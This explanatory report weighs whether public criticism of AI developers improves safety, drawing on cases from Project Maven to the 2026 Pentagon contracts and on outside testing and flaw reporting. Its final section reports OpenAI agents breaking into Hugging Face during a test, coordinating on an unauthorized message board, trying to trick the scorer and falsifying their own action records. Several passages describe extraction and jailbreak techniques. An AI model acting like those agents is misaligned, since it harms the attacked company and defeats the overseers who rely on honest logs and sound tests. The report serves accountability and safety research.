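# Does criticism of AI development help? Outside safety work, accountability and the free-riding argument

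## What are critics and defenders of AI developers arguing about?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and researchers, charities, journalists, officials and some of the companies' own employees publicly criticize how they do it. Many of these critics say they make AI safer by finding faults the companies missed, doing their own safety research and holding the companies to their promises. The companies' defenders reply that critics benefit from safety work that others pay for, push development in directions nobody intended, or delay beneficial technology. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as whether a company changed anything because of criticism, and partly about fairness, which data alone won't settle.

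### Terms

A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. A critic is a person or organization that publicly faults how developers build AI, and critics can include a developer's own employees.

Safety work finds, measures or reduces the harm an AI system could do. Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more. In the restaurant, whoever checks the fridge temperature does safety work and whoever installs a second oven does capabilities work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* for a similarly wide meaning, in which AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm is bias, loss of privacy, misinformation or catastrophe. They also show that many people in the field talk as if the term covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. The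 wide meaning suits a comparison of critics better, because under the narrow one, finding racial bias in a hiring model would not count as a contribution to safety.

Safety work and capabilities work are hard to separate in practice. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reduced chat models' results on ordinary ability tests to one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests followed that score. For MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher score on such a test as progress on safety. This would be safety-washing, or presenting work or policy as safety to look more careful than one is. The models compared are now old, and a low correlation would not prove that a test is good. Still, the worry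 applies to critics as much as to companies, since an outsider's safety test may also measure little besides general ability.

External scrutiny is the examination of a developer's models or conduct by people the developer does not employ. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that outsiders can check a developer's claims and find faults the developer overlooked or preferred not to look for. They cite the tobacco industry, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, as a cautionary case. They also warn that bad scrutiny can falsely reassure everyone, as Enron's auditors did.

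In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a restaurant owner who must explain a failed inspection to a council that can shut the kitchen is accountable, while one who only pins the report to the door is just transparent. Critics don't need legal powers to hold a company to account, since a journalist can be the forum and bad publicity can be the consequence. Someone other than the forum can also impose the consequence, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But a critic has not held a company to account in this sense if the company can ignore the complaint without risk.

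A public good is something people can use without paying for it and without using it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Suppose the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them (the entry uses these numbers for a radio station). If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the light may never go up even though both would gain from sharing the cost.

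Free-riding is taking the benefit of a shared effort without bearing a fair share of its cost, as Sally does when she walks home under a light that Bob paid for. Her walking there costs him nothing. The usual moral complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, is therefore one of unfairness: she claims a privilege that depends on other people not claiming it too. It follows that proof of free-riding by critics would not be proof that they do damage. (People can also free-ride on the policing of free-riders and rule-breakers, which goes by the name of second-order free-riding.)

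### Five kinds of criticism

"Criticism" covers activities that have little in common, and only some of them are themselves safety work.

1. Reporting a fault in a model. A researcher discovers that a chatbot will help to empty a stranger's bank account if the user claims to be writing a novel, and tells the company or the public. This is safety work, since it finds a harm.

2. Auditing or scoring a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a high bar for the word "audit": outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. Embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, would be one way of getting such access. Most outside assessments, *Frontier AI Auditing* adds, still rely on public information and public products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),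 for example, graded companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards a developer will have at which level of model capability. For commitments to outside review it gave the technology company G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each. An audit that tests safeguards is safety work. Grades like these measure what companies have promised on paper, so they are closer to pressure.

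3. Exposing a company's conduct. A former employee shows a reporter that managers cut testing short to meet a launch date. The disclosure tests nothing. It presses the company to do the testing.

4. Campaigning for law. This also presses others. The research behind a campaign may be another matter, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini count proposals for governing AI as part of the safety field.

5. Calling for development to slow or stop. The caller has no training run to halt, so everything depends on persuading those who do. The best-known call, for a research moratorium in 2023, drew broad support from people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms, according to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

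Pressing others to do safety work is no less worthwhile than doing it oneself. A newspaper story that leads a company to hire ten testers yields more safety work than the reporter could have done alone. But a campaign for more testing produces none if nobody acts on it, whereas a fault report is a finding even if the company never reads it.

### The camps

Some critics think advanced AI could kill or disempower much of humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as representatives of this view.

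Some critics focus on the harms AI systems already do to people, such as bias in hiring or surveillance. Timnit Gebru, prominent among them, has questioned how much serious attention talk of extinction deserves.

Safety researchers employed by AI developers have access that outsiders mostly lack, but their employer's interests may conflict with their findings. Those who fault their employer in public also count as critics.

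Finally, some people think the criticism itself is harmful. In January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry, complained that a "doomer narrative" was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. By September he was putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and calling AI leaders irresponsible for spreading the idea, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him calling such predictions "hurtful" the same week. Nvidia would lose sales if developers slowed down, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't refute it. His targets include the heads of AI companies, so the dispute isn't simply between companies and outsiders.

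The two camps of critics have little to do with each other in print. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics (the usual academic label for the study of present harms) and found that 83.1% of ties were within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified 95.4% of some 3,500 papers as "disengagement" and found only 32 that set out to discredit the other side. They used a language model to sort the papers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the lack of engagement is clear.

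When the camps do argue with each other, the main charge against the catastrophe camp is that it draws money, talent and attention to speculative disasters while people suffer harm now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a version of this charge, reporting that none of 2,182 AI safety papers named Black communities. But only 28 of those papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk, which complicates the charge. Much of the field studies what models do, for instance how users trick them into breaking their own rules, and says little about who gets hurt, whether now or in a catastrophe. Because critics don't share a single programme, evidence that a bias researcher improved a product is almost no help in judging whether a campaign for a moratorium did any good.

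### Five claims

Most of what the two sides say comes down to five propositions:

1. Critics contribute labour. They do safety work that would otherwise not get done, or not as well.
2. Critics create accountability. Because of them, developers have to explain their conduct to somebody who can impose a cost.
3. Critics shape development, sometimes against their own aims. A warning about how powerful AI could become might, for instance, attract people who want to build it.
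4. Critics free-ride. They benefit from safety work that developers pay for and don't bear a fair share of the cost.
5. Critics delay benefits. Useful AI reaches people later than it would have, or never.

All three claims can be true of a single episode, so accepting the first two doesn't require rejecting the last. In a hypothetical case, an outside tester finds a medical chatbot recommending dangerous doses for children. A newspaper prints the story, the health regulator demands an explanation, and the company postpones its launch by three months to fix the fault. The tester has contributed labour, and the company has had to answer to a body that could have fined it. But patients whom the chatbot would have advised well went without it for three months. Whether the episode was worth it depends on how many children the fix protected and how much the other patients lost by waiting, neither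 of which can be determined from the three claims alone.

### What would have happened anyway

Criticism helps if things turn out better than they would have without it. The difference between those two outcomes is the criticism's counterfactual effect. The fact that a change came after criticism is weak evidence of such an effect.

Suppose a company's engineers notice on 1 March that its chatbot leaks users' home addresses, and they schedule a repair for 20 March. On 10 March a critic who knows nothing of this publicly reports the same fault, and the repair goes out on 20 March as planned. The report had no effect on the repair, though to outsiders a fix ten days after a complaint looks like a success for the critic. The report still had some value, because users who read it could stop typing in their addresses. If the company had instead rushed the repair out on 12 March in response, the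 critic could claim to have prevented eight days of leaks. Any harm from telling thieves about the fault two days before it was fixed would have to be subtracted from that benefit, as would any harm from other repairs the engineers dropped to do this one.

When a company fixes a problem after being criticized, only the company can see whether the repair was already scheduled. It has a motive to say it was going to act anyway, and the critic has a motive to claim the credit. Outsiders often can't tell whether the criticism caused the fix without internal records or a comparison with similar companies that faced no complaint.

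A further complication favours critics. Perhaps the engineers scheduled the repair for March rather than some time next year because they expected somebody outside to find the leak sooner or later. Bovens notes that accountability works partly through anticipation. In that case, the general presence of critics affected the repair a good deal, even though this particular critic did not. Whether the company would have acted without this complaint is therefore a separate question from whether it would have acted in a world where nobody complains, and the second is much harder to answer.

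Criticism can also change a company's behavior without having merit. In a 2024 forum exchange, one participant argued that criticism of AI companies is a public good that too few people have reason to supply. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose project AI Lab Watch rated the companies on safety, replied, "Criticism isn't obviously good by default." He preferred to call the work evaluation, thought it was often important that it track the truth, and said that noticing what companies do well is often helpful too. His point bears on how to score all five claims. A false report that a company skipped a safety test might well lead managers to order the test again to quiet the story, but the engineers who spend a week repeating it can't work on a real fault during that time.

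## How have safety-minded critics and AI developers treated each other?

Since 2018, AI developers have given in to critics, hired them, ignored them and subpoenaed them. Most of the well-documented cases involve Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so these cases may not be typical of the industry.

### Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, under a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and a dozen employees later resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published principles that ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, 2018).

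This episode is among the strongest evidence that criticism changed a decision. The contract was lucrative, and Google probably would not have dropped it if its staff had been content. But Google removed its public pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), less than seven years after making it.

### Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21

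Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 she and five co-authors submitted a paper on large language models, the kind of AI that now powers chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft that set out four risks:

- Training the models uses a lot of energy and money.
- The training text is too vast for anyone to check it for racism and other abuse.
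- The models draw research effort away from AI that might understand language or need less data.
- Fluent text makes it easy to fool people.

Google's own search engine ran on such a model.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that its authors had given Google one day to review it. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work, but argued that it was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His account makes Dean's reasons look unusual, though it doesn't prove they were a pretext.

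The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. Dean said she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a last date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. In an email to colleagues, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she had written that more internal documents would change nothing and suggested they consider outside pressure. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had got technology companies to start reporting their diversity figures.

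More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry and announced changes but did not release the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). It tied senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, promised a simpler process for publishing research and wrote new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologized for the company's handling of the matter. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) quotes Gebru's reply that Google was now doing some of what she had presumably "got fired asking for", without holding anybody responsible. None of the announced changes addressed the risks described in her paper, which she and her co-authors published the following month.

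On the day of the apology, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Google said she had taken confidential documents and colleagues' private data off its network. Mitchell said she had been using software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had voiced concern about retaliation when Google suspended her access. Both accounts could be true, since Google could have been enforcing a real rule and also have wanted her to leave.

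### DeepMind answers Yudkowsky, 2022

Some critics care more about having their arguments answered than about changing a policy. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. That August, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, recorded where they agreed and disagreed with the list and with each other. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.) One disputed point was whether the first group with a controllable superhuman AI would have to use it for a drastic act to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. That depends partly on how hard international cooperation would be, and several team members were more hopeful about cooperation than Yudkowsky was.

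People on AI forums have since argued about whether replies like this are enough. Some think the executives who take the risk should defend it in person against their strongest critics. Others say a good technical answer is equally good whoever gives it. Which side is right depends on what the reply is for. The researchers are probably better placed than their chief executive to judge whether Yudkowsky's argument is sound. But their reply falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a researcher's opinion doesn't commit the company to anything and the company faces no consequence if the answer is poor.

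### OpenAI's board, 2023

Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a CSET paper, *Decoding Intentions*, about "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender financially, politically or in reputation if it breaks its word. In one case study, on how companies release language models, *Decoding Intentions* listed criticisms of OpenAI's launches and treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a sign of restraint.

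In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by lying to other board members to get her removed. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The board was already discussing whether to fire Altman, and it fired him on 17 November. Toner says it did so because he had withheld information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Most of the staff then threatened to quit. Altman came back within days, and most of the old board left. Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

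There is little evidence that Altman's firing was a fight between safety and profit, though people often describe it that way. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI chose what to publish, but Toner's account is compatible with it. She accused Altman of misleading the board and denied that a technical advance had frightened anyone. By her account, the paper mattered because of how Altman responded to it.

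The crisis shows that formal power can be of little use. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale agreed, but it couldn't enforce the dismissal against opposition from employees whose shares stood to be worth millions of dollars. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. She thought this had helped the board to act, since Silicon Valley could not ruin her reputation in Washington.

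### Resignations and the "right to warn", 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had at first backed Altman's firing, left the company. So did Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said managers had not given his team the resources they promised. OpenAI broke up the team. Eleven days after his post, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded.

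In June, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without fear of punishment. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*.

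According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also had an anonymous hotline for employees, but it had announced that in March with the WilmerHale findings, so the letter didn't prompt it. OpenAI had also begun to drop the exit agreements that threatened departing critics' shares, after a news report in May. Little clearly changed because of the letter, though it may have made those earlier promises harder to go back on.

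Platformer was also disappointed by the lack of detail. In the newspaper story that accompanied the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made a single specific allegation, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories had a fair excuse, since their complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. But readers couldn't tell whether they had a lot to reveal or very little.

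### Subpoenas and campaign money, 2025–26

OpenAI later clashed with outside critics too. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had campaigned for an AI safety law in California and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Calvin said the subpoena asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Other nonprofits reported similar demands.

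OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders and now a competitor. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about Musk's money, at least for a group that had entered the case, but it explains much less well why OpenAI would need messages about a state law. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena costs a small charity far more, relative to its budget, than sending one costs OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it didn't seem great and that saying so might endanger his career.

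In March 2026, Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, as chief futurist, criticized ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on frontier developers and was running for Congress that year. An affiliate of Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm a16z and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, had reportedly spent $3.7 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. Achiam said the ads were close to self-parody, and that attacking Bores over an unpopular technology would only make him look like the people's champion.

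On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Transformer reported that nine conservative organizations formed the Alliance for a Better Future and planned to spend more than $10 million on advertising and advocacy for children, workers and creators. These organizations criticize the industry, but catastrophe is not their main concern. The general election is on 3 November, so nobody can yet say what the spending achieved. But developers are already funding opposite sides, and a critic who runs for office can expect well-funded opposition from part of the industry.

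### The Pentagon again, 2026

Eight years after Maven, the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign on those terms. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. A judge temporarily halted the designation in March. OpenAI signed. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

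Google signed as well, after close to 600 employees had signed an open letter against the deal. About 1,000 eventually signed, a quarter of the number who had signed against Maven. This time managers told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the contract and called it shameful. An anonymous DeepMind researcher cited in Nolan's report said that the company's memo on military partnerships did not explicitly mention the agreement and that some colleagues had not heard of the protest letter.

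Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave some reasons why employees have less leverage now. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and after Maven, Google shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organize. Google could also say that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just punished the one company that refused.

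Google's and OpenAI's contracts seem to differ. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards if they blocked something lawful that the government wanted to do. OpenAI's contract appeared to contain at least some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance. This difference may not show that louder protest won better terms. OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, and its business depends heavily on consumers, who can cancel a subscription more easily than they can give up Google.

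### Pacing the frontier, July to September 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In 2024, four current OpenAI employees would sign a letter only anonymously. The companies' endorsement made signing much safer. Some critics complain that the wording was loose enough for a company to endorse it without changing what it does.

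On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Three days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

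Toner's idea of costly signals is useful for comparing these answers. Musk risked almost nothing with his post, and he could contradict it next week. Altman also risked little by agreeing in general terms. He risked more with his pledge on evaluators, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive, and OpenAI would look bad if they didn't. Zuckerberg declined the proposal but pointed to a delay that Meta had made, which is arguably a better signal than agreeing with an essay.

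It is unclear how much of this was due to critics. OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training over the summer. Those events might have led to similar promises without the employees' statement. But critics had spent years proposing outside evaluation and coordinated slowdowns, and an executive deciding what to promise after an accident will probably start with existing proposals.

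### Five ways developers respond

The responses fall into five types, some of them easier to document than others.

1. Arguing back. DeepMind's answer to Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because the team took his points one at a time and said where it agreed.

2. Conceding. Google gave up Maven, which is what the protesters had asked for.

3. Hiring. Anthropic hired Leike within two weeks of his attack on OpenAI. The criticism was of a competitor, so Anthropic gained a researcher without having to admit a fault. Hiring a critic of one's own products is riskier. Google had employed and promoted Gebru, who was already known for showing that facial recognition worked worse on women and people of color, and the relationship soured when she turned to Google's language models.

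4. Ignoring. If the anonymous researcher's account is right, Google's answer to the 2026 letter was a memo about military work that left out the contract in question.

5. Retaliating. This is the hardest to establish, because the developer nearly always has another reason to offer: Mitchell broke security rules, or Encode had joined a lawsuit. The clearest case is probably Altman's alleged attempt to push Toner off the board after her paper, since it was aimed at one person over one publication. Even so, it rests largely on the word of someone who later voted to fire him.

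A company can respond to critics in several ways at once. On the same day in February 2021, Google apologized for its treatment of one critic and fired another.

### Do insiders carry more weight than outsiders?

A natural hypothesis is that developers listen to people they need, such as employees, investors and officials, and can afford to disregard everyone else.

Employees have the best record of getting what they want, though it is uneven. They won in 2018 and lost at Google in 2026. Their largest show of strength, in November 2023, restored a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Employees may well have more power than outsiders, but safety-minded critics may not gain much from it, because most of a company's staff will usually have a stake in its growth.

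Less evidence is available about investors' influence. Transformer reported that OpenAI shelved plans for erotic content in ChatGPT after staff and investors raised concerns, but no public evidence shows how much each group influenced the decision.

Critics who get the government's attention may not like how it responds. Officials have power because they can pass laws and cancel contracts, but in the Pentagon dispute they used it to demand fewer restrictions on AI, the opposite of what the protesting employees wanted.

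Outsiders have the least leverage but the most freedom to speak. Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author at the University of Washington, could give the draft paper to a journalist because she had tenure. She asked the journalist not to name their co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions. Outsiders do better when insiders supply them with evidence. Reporters got OpenAI to change its exit agreements within weeks by showing what they contained, which former employees then confirmed in public. The general warnings in the 2024 letter had no comparable effect. It probably helped that the exit agreements were embarrassing and easy to fix, whereas a Pentagon contract is expensive to give up.

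These episodes can't settle the question, because they are the ones that made news. An engineer who privately persuades her manager to delay a launch leaves no public record, and neither does an outsider whose email goes unanswered. The list therefore understates how often insiders succeed if there are many engineers like her, and overstates outsiders' influence if many emails are ignored. The critics also asked for very different things, so a comparison of success rates partly measures how much each demand would have required companies to give up. A better test would take a complete set of complaints, such as every safety concern that several developers received in one year from staff, shareholders, officials and the public, and track what the company did about each. This would require internal records that developers have not released.

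## What safety work do outsiders do?

People who don't work for a developer test its models, report faults in them, investigate accidents and study harms the developer has published little about. There is good evidence that they do a lot of this work. It is less clear how far this supports the claim that critics contribute labor, because many of these people don't publicly criticize anyone and much of the work depends on access that developers choose to give.

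### Measuring what models can do

An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and records which ones it completes. The result is a score or a list of dangerous things the model can and can't do.

AI developers are among the main users of outside safety work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on an October 2024 workshop where Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) at OpenAI, described what the company gets from outsiders. Some look for new risks, and OpenAI turns their discoveries into tests. Government AI safety institutes and other specialists assess particular dangers. OpenAI also supports academic work on better ways of testing.

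Developers already test their own models, but a buyer or regulator has more reason to trust a good score if an outsider designed the test. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained at the same workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders also know things that a company's staff don't. Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal red team, said she brings in outside experts on specific types of harm.

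Some evidence suggests that outside testing produces new findings as well as more believable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic said that government researchers with access to their models found a range of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The companies might have found these eventually, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate what they missed. Government testers who work by invitation are not critics, though, so this is evidence for outside testing in general rather than for criticism.

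### Finding and reporting faults

In late 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, would start printing fragments of names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data if a user asked it to repeat certain words a thousand times. They worked with OpenAI, which repaired the fault before they published it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025). This is a clear case of outside safety work on a product that was already on the market.

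A company can miss faults like this because it has too few testers. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and some flaws only appear after release. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' safety teams may not be large or diverse enough to represent all those users. They list weaknesses that outsiders found in released models. Some involve languages with little training text, and others let a customer remove a model's safeguards while adapting it. But an outsider to one company may work for another. Nicholas Carlini was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when he described at the 2024 workshop how he had got models to reveal personal information.

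Outsiders often have to break a company's rules to do this work. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing that turns up such faults. A company could close a tester's account without explanation, or sue. The co-authors knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In their one detailed example, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

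Longpre and colleagues withheld most other details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can judge how common or how justified the suspensions were. Their account of how researchers reacted comes from informal conversations with colleagues, some of whom avoided the most sensitive faults for fear of losing access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred from testing altogether, so the real effect could be larger than they describe.

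Their remedy has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Testers have to report faults promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid damage and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic both reserved for themselves at the time. The promise covers only civil suits, because a company can't waive criminal law.

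The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects testers' accounts. Either a trusted body such as a university vets researchers in advance, or the company offers a transparent appeal after a suspension. This is harder to arrange than the legal promise because a company has to decide immediately whether someone trying to extract dangerous instructions is acting in good faith, while a court can decide months later. A researcher and a criminal may also type the same thing. Vetting in advance handles this better than appeals do, but it favors people affiliated with a university.

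Developers have adopted only some of this. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues, who report this, have a stake in the claim, but it is still one of the better-documented cases of outsiders changing a developer's policy. They add that the scope of the protection remained ambiguous. A year later, in February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor that organizations can adopt for people testing their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that it covers research on safety and unexpected behavior as well as security. It protects testers only at companies that adopt it.

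Outside testers need a reliable way to report flaws as well as protection from lawsuits. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that people either email a flaw to the developer, after which nobody hears of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company. In 2025 he and colleagues from more than a dozen institutions proposed a standard report form, legal and technical protection for testers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass reports to every affected developer and track how each one responded. At present, whoever finds a flaw has to tell each company separately, even though a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar designs or training data.

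In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a website where a user fills in at least six fields and can address one report of an AI flaw to many developers, security bodies and incident databases (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Anthropic and Google were among its design advisers. The site is still a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organizations, so it has not yet been shown to get more flaws fixed. People who file these reports are often unpaid, which raises the question of who should pay for this work.

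### Investigating incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI investigated and also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, for an outside assessment. That assessment is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

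OpenAI gave the three investigators a good deal:

- six days on its premises, up from the two it had first planned
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the text in which the models reasoned before acting
- about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission
- conversations with nine researchers
- free use of an OpenAI model for analysis, which they estimate at $400,000 worth of credits

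They took no payment. They could ask for more data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

The terms were restrictive. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the arrangement. The investigators say they noted in the text every redaction that was important to their conclusions, such as some details of how the main model was trained.

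They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that their main purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

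OpenAI published its own report the same day and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and later says that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right answer because they were reasoning about the scorer. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but the emphasis matters because a developer who took away only the first explanation might concentrate on hiding the solutions, which would do little to stop an agent from trying to fool the scorer.

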